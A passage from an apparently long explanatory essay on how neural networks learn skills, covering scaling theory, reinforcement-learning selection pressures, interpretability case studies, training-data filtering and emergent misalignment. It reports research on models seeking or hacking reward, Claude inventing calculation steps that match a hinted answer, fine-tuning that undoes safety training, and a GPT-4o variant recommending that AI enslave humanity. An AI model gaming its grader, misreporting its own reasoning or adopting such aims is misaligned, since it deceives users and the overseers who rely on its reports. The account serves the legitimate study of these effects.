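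A loss of 2.00000 would fall only to 1.99993, while the model's score on a test of such sums would rise from 0.1% to 100%. A developer watching only the total loss could not tell that the model had learned this skill. Ten thousand skills with the same effect on the loss would together lower it by 0.69 nats, which anyone would notice, but the total would not show which skills the model had learned.

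A model can still get plenty of practice at a rare skill. A training set of a trillion tokens would contain ten million of these answers, enough to cover every pair of three-digit numbers several times if the pairs were evenly spread.

Researchers can recover some of the detail hidden by the average loss if they measure the loss separately for different groups of examples. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who did this for a language model and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. Tracking a particular skill this way requires knowing which tokens to group together.

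### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

If a model gains skills one at a time, its loss should fall in steps. In practice, the loss falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, reconcile these by supposing that there are very many steps and that most are tiny. They make three assumptions:

- Predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it.
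- Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
- The share of predictions that use each quantum follows a power law. For the k-th most common quantum, the share p_k is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is some positive number.

Say that having the right quantum lowers the loss on a prediction from b to a. After a network has learned the first n quanta, only the predictions that need a missing one still cost b, so the average loss is

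L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

When n is large, the sum in brackets is close to a constant times n^−α, so the loss above the floor a also follows a power law.

For example, if α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1, the shares are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, scaled to add up to 1.

| Skills learned | Share of predictions that use the latest skill | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
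| 1 | 60.8% | 0.392 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 0.240 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.173 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 0.058 |
| 20 | 0.15% | 0.030 |
| 40 | 0.04% | 0.015 |

Once the network has ten skills, each doubling of the number of skills roughly halves the loss. A graph of the loss would look smooth, even though the network gains each skill in a single step.

Michaud and colleagues then connect the number of skills to the size of the training run. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network twice as large can hold twice as many skills. If every skill needs a fixed number of examples, rarer skills need a larger dataset. If that number is 100, the 10th skill in the table's example needs about 16,000 training examples and the 20th about 66,000, so learning twice as many skills takes about four times the data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this theory to developers who are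 short of fresh text, and notes that repeated passes over a corpus create no new rare skills.

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones add up to an odd number, and some puzzles come up far more often than others. As the networks got more parameters or data, they solved individual puzzles suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the data was designed to suit it.

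The evidence from real language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models of different sizes, on about ten million tokens. The loss dropped at one particular model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. They explain the gradual improvement by supposing that most predictions draw on many quanta at once, but we would also expect it if there were no quanta. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation and call discreteness "probably our riskiest assumption".

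They also looked for quanta directly, by grouping tokens for which the loss would push the model's parameters in similar directions. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of places where the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08, which was based on the models' loss. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the two values agree only loosely.

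Frequency probably isn't the only thing that decides the order in which a network learns skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. The paper offers an alternative in which the network learns skills one after another, like dominoes falling, so learning twice as many takes only twice as many steps. Some skills also depend on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites a 2026 study of language models partway through training, which found that they learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

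Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could use the theory to forecast when a network will learn a skill, by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. For the three-digit sums, that frequency was one in 100,000 tokens. If a network needs 100 examples, it should learn to add after about ten million tokens. But nobody knows how many examples a large model needs to learn addition, and if it needed 10,000, the forecast would be a billion tokens.

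### Combinations of skills

A user might ask a language model for a sonnet about contract law that contains a correct sum, and the training data may include no such sonnet. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal try to explain how a model could still write one.

One theory assumes that each piece of text draws on several skills, chosen more or less at random from a long list. It also assumes that a model with a lower loss makes fewer mistakes on questions that test its understanding of the text, and it relies on the observation that larger models have a lower loss. It defines competence at a skill as success on the pieces of text that use it.

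The argument relies on averages. Suppose a model fails on 5% of texts, and each text uses four skills. Skills with a failure rate above 20% can then account for at most a quarter of all uses of skills, because otherwise the overall failure rate would exceed 5%. Because the skills mix at random, Arora and Goyal can prove tighter limits, including similar ones for pairs and larger sets of skills. Roughly speaking, if a larger model halves the error, it handles sets of 2k skills as well as the smaller model handled sets of k skills.

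The number of possible combinations grows quickly as more skills are combined. Ten thousand skills make about 50 million pairs but more than 400 trillion sets of four. A training set of ten trillion tokens cannot contain an example of each set of four, so a model that handles most of them must handle many that were absent from its training data.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that text mixes skills at random. Real text mixes them very unevenly, with far more sonnets about love than about contract law, and a model might do well on the common mixtures and badly on the rest. The theory also takes the list of skills as given. It offers a reason to expect that a model which can write sonnets and discuss contracts will at some size do both together, but it doesn't explain why a model would learn to write sonnets at all.

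### Different rules can fit the same data

A low loss on the training data does not determine what a model will do with new inputs. Suppose a network trains on pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112, but only on pairs that add up to 112 or less. Ordinary addition fits every example, and so does the wraparound addition that Nanda and colleagues used, which starts again from 0 at 113. For 60 + 70, ordinary addition gives 130 and wraparound addition gives 17, and nothing in the data or the loss favours either answer.

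Many other rules fit the training data perfectly. The training set covers 6,441 pairs and leaves out 6,328. If the network can give any answer from 0 to 224 to each missing pair, the number of such rules has nearly 15,000 digits.

Training still ends with one of these rules. Researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever makes some rules more likely than others, such as the network's design, its starting values and how the training algorithm takes its steps. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, treats the bias that the training algorithm imposes as one of the subject's main questions.

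A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. It scores photographs by adding w₁ if there is a cow and w₂ if there is grass. In the training photographs, cows and grass always appear together and the correct score is 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount at each step because the cow and grass always occur together, so weights that start at 0.04 and 0.01 end at 1.015 and 0.985.

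In a second design, each weight is the square of an adjustable number. The adjustable numbers start at 0.2 and 0.1, so the initial weights and predictions are the same as before. Each training step now changes the adjustable numbers in proportion to their size, so the cow weight stays four times as large as the grass weight, and training ends with weights of 1.6 and 0.4. For a cow on a beach, the original model gives a score of 1.015 and the redesigned one gives 1.6, although both had the same data, objective and initial predictions.

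In this case we can calculate the bias exactly. For large networks, researchers mostly rely on broad tendencies, such as learning simple rules before complicated ones. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning often proceeds this way, along with a small demonstration. An agent on a grid learned to reach a piece of cheese, which was in the top-left corner about a third of the time and anywhere on the grid otherwise. At first the agent moved up and left at random. Next it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Later it went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

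A developer who stopped training in the middle would have an agent that often found the cheese even though it was mostly heading for the corner. Knowing about the bias towards simple rules would help the developer suspect this, though a grid with one piece of cheese is much simpler than a commercial model. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) says that researchers still lack a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines what it does in new environments.

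### What reinforcement learning selects

In reinforcement learning, the grader often checks only the result and not the method used to reach it. *Physics of RL*, an essay that develops a toy mathematical model, points out that a network could in principle earn full reward either by memorising a table of good actions for every training task or by reasoning about what the grader will reward. Networks using these two methods would get the same scores in training but might behave very differently afterwards.

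In biology, the Price equation describes how traits spread under selection. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. The same arithmetic applies when training reweights a model's answers in proportion to reward. Suppose 10% of the answers mention the grader and earn an average reward of 0.8, while the rest average 0.5. The overall average is 0.53 and the covariance is 0.027, so the share of answers that mention the grader rises by 0.027 / 0.53, or about 5 percentage points, to about 15%.

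Training can make a trait more common even when the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this on small language models by rewarding only the quality of their answers. The trait became more common when it was correlated with better answers and less common when it was correlated with worse ones, and the Price equation matched these changes very well. Developers could therefore produce a propensity without targeting it or rewarding it directly. But if no answer showed the trait, training had nothing to select, and the trait stayed at zero.

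The results of reinforcement learning therefore depend a good deal on what the model can already do. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can match different problems with different strategies already in the pretraining data, and that this selection sometimes contributes more than improving any one strategy. The research group Geodesic describes a "rich-get-richer" effect in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. Before training, developers can sample from the model to look for strategies that reinforcement learning might select. A strategy that appears in one answer in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 samples. Sampling can miss strategies that the model would put together only during training.

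In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework for these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls it Trait Selection Decomposition. It aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that had until then been mostly qualitative. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. (An environment is a task or setting with its own grader.)

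Suppose a training run has 10,000 attempts, split evenly between environments. The model can practice a trick that works in only one environment on at most 1,000 attempts if there are ten environments, and on at most ten attempts if there are 1,000. In both cases, it can practice a strategy that works everywhere on all 10,000 attempts, as long as what it learns in one environment carries over to the rest.

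Van der Weij and colleagues give reward seeking as their example of a strategy that works everywhere. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model seeks reward when it reasons about what will score well and acts on that, whereas it hacks its reward when it gets a high score by doing something its designers did not intend. A model that considers faking a test result, decides that the grader would probably notice, and does the work properly is seeking reward without hacking it. Meinke, who co-wrote the framework, describes this as behaving as intended, "but not really for the right reasons".

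*Physics of RL* develops a similar prediction in more detail. In its setup, each attempt uses either reward-seeking reasoning or a skill specific to the environment, and whichever the model uses more improves faster. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill and transfers between environments at least as well as the specific skills do, then training on enough different environments makes it become dominant, even if it is very rare at first. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at the task in one way does not help in the other. A reader's comment on the essay objects that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety could just as well favour careful checking or clear reasoning, which developers would welcome.

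Experiments conflict on whether reinforcement learning makes real models seek reward. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained versions of OpenAI's o3 on documents describing what its grader would reward and what someone else, such as its users, wanted. Versions from later in reinforcement learning favored the grader's criteria more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single model, so it does little to refute the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or its training.

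### Predicting which abilities will appear

A theory of emergence need not refer to any particular ability. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, treat emergence as what happens to performance when data, model size and training steps all grow without limit. They prove that performance converges to a limit only if, among other things, the later blocks of the network do not increase the distance between any two inputs. By their analysis, networks like GPT-2 meet the conditions but networks like GPT-1 do not. The theory may be useful for choosing a design, but it does not predict whether a network will learn a given ability, such as translation or arithmetic, or in what order abilities will appear.

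The other theories are more informative to different degrees:

| Theory | Does it predict that abilities will appear? | Does it predict which ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the loss into entropy and error | No, only that useful abilities would lower the loss | No, since any ability that improves predictions qualifies |
| Quantization model | Yes, as size and data grow | Partly, for a skill whose frequency of use someone can estimate |
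| Skill combination | Yes, for combinations of skills | No, it takes the basic skills as given |
| Selection in reinforcement learning | It predicts which existing traits will spread | Partly, for a trait that someone can measure; variety favours general strategies without settling which |

None of these theories produces a list of future abilities. The quantization model and the selection theories come closest, but both require someone to name the ability or trait first and then measure how often it helps. Michaud and colleagues' method of grouping tokens partly avoids this problem because it can find skills that nobody thought to look for. But they applied it to a model that had finished training, and only to tokens that the model already predicted well.

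## Inspecting trained networks: methods nobody programmed

Theories of training do not settle which method a network will learn, but researchers can try to find out by inspecting a trained network. As the network processes an input, each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the network can record or change these numbers, but they come without labels. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers represent and how the network uses them.

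### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small program that reads a particular fact from a network's activations. To build one that detects nouns, for example, researchers run a language model on many sentences, record the activations at each word, and train the probe to predict from them whether the word is a noun. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain the information in some form. A powerful probe might compute the answer rather than read it from the activations, so researchers often try the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

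A network can also carry information that it never uses. To check for this, researchers change the activations while the network is running and see whether the output changes as they expect. One common intervention, called ablation, deletes a component or replaces it with an average value.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the whole fact or identified the state first. Lindsey and colleagues found activity that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with activity representing California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, though the researchers also found a memorised shortcut working alongside it.

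### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanations come from small networks trained on arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of mathematical tables. One table was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around at 97. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. The researchers represented each number with an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

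Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all the training problems right. It showed very little ability to solve new ones until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to solve nearly all of them. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking.

They had chosen the settings for this run to show how late the improvement could come. In particular, they left out weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and usually helps networks generalise. With larger training sets, accuracy on new problems tended to rise along with accuracy on the training problems. For some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorised, even when they trained on 95% of the entries.

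Power and colleagues noticed that one network trained on addition had arranged the numbers in a circle. Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a circle was for. They used addition modulo 113 and trained a one-layer transformer, with weight decay, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network's method has three steps:

1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
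2. It combines the positions of a and b with the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the matching formula for the sine. This gives the position of a + b.
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The right answer scores 1, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113, which is a whole number of turns.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For 60 + 70, which is 17 modulo 113, frequency 14 gives the right answer a score of 1 and the wrong answer 25 a score of 0.998, because the eight steps from 17 to 25 go almost exactly once around the circle at that frequency. If the network adds the scores from all five frequencies with equal weight, 17 gets 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

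The evidence for this explanation is strong. A formula made only of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hurting performance. Nobody programmed the network to use trigonometry. The training objective only rewarded right answers, and the weight decay favoured small parameters.

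Because they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could also measure how much of it the network had learned at each point in training. They calculated a "restricted loss", keeping only the five frequencies, to see how well the trigonometric method worked alone. They then removed those frequencies and calculated an "excluded loss" on the training problems to see how well the network did from memory.

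| Phase | Passes through the data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Both the ordinary training loss and the excluded loss fall, as the network memorises the training problems | Low |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises, as the network shifts to the trigonometric method | Low |
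| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised answers | Rises suddenly to nearly 100% |

The restricted and excluded losses rely on frequencies that the researchers found in the finished network, so nobody could have calculated either loss during that run. Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

Later work has found the trigonometric method in quite different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes it in a diffusion model (a kind of network that generates images) that learned modular addition from pictures. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites a 2023 study that found other methods in networks without attention, the component that moves information between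 tokens.

Researchers can also miss a tidy method by using the wrong mathematical tool. Networks that had learned multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from the analysis. Multiplication turns into addition if each number is replaced with a kind of logarithm. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, adding the exponents shows that their product is the fifth power, which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7.) When the analysis uses these logarithms, the network's activity reduces to a few frequencies, as it does for addition.

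### A board that was not in the data

The researchers set modular addition directly as a task. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network would also learn something absent from its training data. They used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player needs to know the discs' current colours, many of which will have changed since the discs were placed.

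Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello, using only lists of moves, such as C5 or D6, from 20 million random legal games. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

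A nonlinear probe predicted the contents of each square from the trained network's activations with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one disc, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The intervention worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 mistakes compared with 2.59, and the network could not have copied its responses to those boards from games in the training data.

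Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network did store the board in a simple linear form. Li and colleagues had concluded otherwise because their linear probes had error rates above 20%. Those probes had been trained to tell black discs from white, but the network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right 99.6% of the time at its best layer, compared with 75% for a linear probe for colours. The researchers could then flip a disc in the network's internal board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, with 0.10 mistakes per position.

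The network's internal representation of the board does not fully explain its predictions. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that it may use simpler rules when few squares are empty. Changing the board representation still changed its predictions in these late positions, so it seems to use more than one method.

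The result does not depend on a single network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that these models also learned the board's layout.

### Good predictions without a coherent map

Legal moves alone are poor evidence that a network keeps track of a board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

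In their main experiment, they trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination, and the compass direction of each move. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys, and its next turn was nearly always legal. A probe recovered the current intersection 91% of the time. These results look much like the ones from Othello.

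Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network treated the same place consistently. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from both. The network scored 0.10 on this test, where a true map would score 1. It was also fragile. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, the share fell to 6%.

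A network trained on random wanderings did much better. It still completed 97% of journeys when the researchers replaced half of its turns with random legal ones. But it scored only 0.50 on the consistency test, and the map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets that would have to pass over other streets. Occasional errors do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers added random errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan.

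The same tests gave different results for two versions of Othello-GPT that had the same design and objective but different training data. The network trained on random games passed and represented the board coherently, but the one trained on championship games failed to recognise most cases in which different openings led to the same board. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules. There were also far fewer championship games, about 140,000 against more than 20 million random ones, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

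Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained on planetary orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation. After training on 10 million simulated sequences, it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet and fitted a formula to its answers. In Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The fitted formulas were nonsense, such as the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and each of five samples of solar systems gave a different one. Fitting formulas to the answers of a comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

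This test shows what the network uses when it learns a new task from a limited number of examples. The network might contain a useful regularity that the further training did not use, or it might have learned a different regularity that was good enough to predict orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence for a different regularity. They first identified a problem with how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own arbitrary token, so neighbouring positions looked as unrelated as distant ones at the start of training. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

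When the network received 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly, but the force only roughly. This is close to Kepler's description of orbits, which came before Newton's. When the network received only the two most recent positions, the probes recovered the force almost exactly and the ellipse only roughly. This design change seems to have changed the method the network learned. The network that received 100 positions also made better predictions, so a developer trying only to lower the prediction error would not have chosen the version with Newton's force.

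These findings rest on probes, so they are weaker evidence than the intervention tests on Othello-GPT. Liu and colleagues, who knew Newton's law before they began, also point out that probing requires researchers to know what to look for.

### How a commercial model adds

Commercial language models are harder to inspect because they are much larger and learn many things at once. One component often has several unrelated functions. Circuit tracing, the method behind Anthropic's 2025 account of how Claude adds numbers, uses a simplified stand-in for the model. The stand-in has 30 million components, called features, which represent a single recognisable idea more often than the original model's components do. For a given prompt, Lindsey and colleagues graph which features influenced which others, remove the minor connections, and test the rest by suppressing or boosting the same features in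 the original model.

The graph for 36 + 59 contains the two pathways described earlier, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. If this account is right, a poor estimate of the size should tend to produce answers that are off by ten. Forgetting a carry in the school method often produces the same error, so it would be hard to tell the two methods apart by their mistakes.

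A model's own account of its method can also be wrong. When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude described carrying the 1, which didn't match what it had done internally. Anthropic found similar mismatches on some other math problems. When Claude worked through a problem involving the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the activity inside the model. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that would lead to that answer.

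Nikankin and colleagues (2024, cited in Vafa and colleagues, 2025) described a language model's arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules instead of one general procedure. Claude's pathways fit this description fairly well. The trigonometric method in Nanda and colleagues' networks is more unified, perhaps because those networks had only one task to learn.

Researchers using circuit tracing were also surprised to find that Claude can plan rhymes in advance. They had set out to show that it writes rhyming poetry one word at a time and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line. After a line ending in "grab it", the model already had "rabbit" active as a possible ending before it began the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit". They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may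 have missed it in others.

### What inspection can and cannot establish

The stronger cases are evidence that a network trained on prediction can learn more than surface patterns. Researchers found Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board precisely enough to change one disc and say which moves the network would then predict. Nobody had programmed the board or included it in the data. The taxi and planet experiments show that a network can predict very well without learning such a representation, so researchers have to check each case.

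Researchers have not yet looked for an internal mechanism behind most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Lindsey and colleagues call their findings existence proofs and warn that the sample is biased because they chose cases where the method worked. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

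Inspection also usually starts from an ability that somebody has already noticed. A network that has not begun to learn addition contains no adding mechanism to find. The closest this work comes to an early warning is Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss, which began to fall thousands of passes before the test score rose. A developer who knew a mechanism from one training run could look for early signs of it in the next, but this would help only if the new network learned the same ability in a similar way.

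## Experiments that change the training data or the reward

Researchers who inspect a finished network can sometimes tell how it adds numbers or keeps track of a game board, but they can rarely tell which part of the training caused it to learn this. To find out, they can change one thing that developers specify, such as the data or the reward, then train the model again and compare the results. If nothing else differs between the two models, the change is the likely cause of any difference in behavior. Few people can afford to train a large model twice, so most of these experiments use small models or change only the fine-tuning.

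### Translations that got in by accident

PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google announced in 2022, could translate between English and dozens of other languages. Translation programs are usually trained on example translations, but PaLM's developers had not deliberately included any. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translations that had ended up in the training data unintentionally.

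They used software to label the language of each token and pick out passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. They then searched those passages for pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning. They found more than 30 million pairs, with at least thousands for every language, including Bengali, the subject of a well-known claim that a model translated a language without training. Only 0.34% of all passages contained such a pair. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only whole sentences translated to or from English.

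The French–English pairs in PaLM's training data were good enough to train an ordinary translation program. Briakou and colleagues trained one on 3.3 million of them, and it scored 37.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. A program trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection scored 38.1. PaLM was not trained specifically to translate, but its training data did include translations.

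To test whether PaLM needed the translations, the researchers trained new models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on samples of PaLM's training text, removing one kind of passage after another. They replaced the removed passages with other text so that every model trained on the same amount. The table gives BLEU scores for translating into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

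| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without passages containing translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Also without other bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Also without other non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up 0.5% of the training examples, but removing them cut the smaller model's translation score by more than half. The larger model's score fell by less than two points, or by three points when the prompt included five example translations. The larger model trained without translations still translated far better than the smaller model trained with them.

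Even after the researchers removed nearly all the non-English text, the larger model could still translate from some languages, though only those written in the Latin alphabet. It may have learned from non-English passages that the software missed, or used similarities between these languages and English. The results suggest that removing translations would have affected the full PaLM even less, but nobody has tested this, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Both sizes also trained on the same number of examples, so the larger model was probably undertrained.

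The search found that the amount of ordinary text in a language correlated strongly (0.94) with the number of translations. PaLM's developers could therefore have guessed from the number of German pages alone that the training text also contained many German translations.

The researchers also looked at the labels that came before translations in the training text. The usual test prompt labels the target language in English, as in "French:", but many web pages use "Français:". Switching to the language's own name raised PaLM's scores for translating out of English by about 14 points on another 100-point scale, mainly because the model wrote in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%. Earlier tests without examples had therefore underestimated what PaLM could do. The benefit disappeared when the prompt included five examples.

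### Filtering out hazardous biology

Removing training data can also be a safety measure. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models with little knowledge of biological weapons. They studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A developer cannot recall such a model, and others can often undo its safety training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

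The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To filter the data, they compiled a list of technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Their stronger filter discarded all the flagged documents. A more selective filter, used for the last part of training, passed them to a small classifier meant to separate hazardous biology from harmless biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computing. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same amount.

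O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions about laboratory techniques and viruses. The questions were harmless in themselves but related to weapons. Each had four options, so guessing would score 25%. They trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50%. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but no worse on unrelated tests.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of related text, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. One explanation is that those safeguards change what a model tends to do but leave the capability in place, whereas the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work by Jain and others, who describe fine-tuning as adding a thin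 "wrapper" that further training can easily remove.

However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt, where a web search could put it. They had learned to read and reason from the rest of their training. Adding a post-training safeguard helped, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

Filtering worked better here than it did for translation in the larger of Briakou and colleagues' models. One likely reason is that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than they needed to, including plenty of harmless biology. Another is that the test depended largely on specialised facts, which appear in documents that a filter can recognise. Persuasion or arithmetic would be much harder to filter out because they appear in all kinds of text. A larger model might infer some of the missing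 biology from what remained, and an experiment at one model size cannot rule that out.

### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

A model can also learn more from its training data than its developers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples. In each, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

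The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against what its developers and users would want. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions fixed in advance, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

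Betley and colleagues used several other datasets to find out what had caused the change:

| Fine-tuning data | Possible cause it tests | Result on the open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Code with flaws that the assistant does not mention | | About 20% misaligned |
| Secure code for the same kinds of request | Any fine-tuning on code | No misalignment |
| Flawed code that the user requests for a computer security class | The flawed code itself | Almost no misalignment |
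| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Training to obey harmful requests | Much less misalignment, though the model accepted harmful requests more often |

The security class is the most informative comparison because the assistant writes the same code in both cases and only the request differs. When the user asks for insecure code for a class, the code is an honest answer rather than a hidden flaw. So what the model learned depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions. A developer who checked only the code could not have told the two datasets apart.

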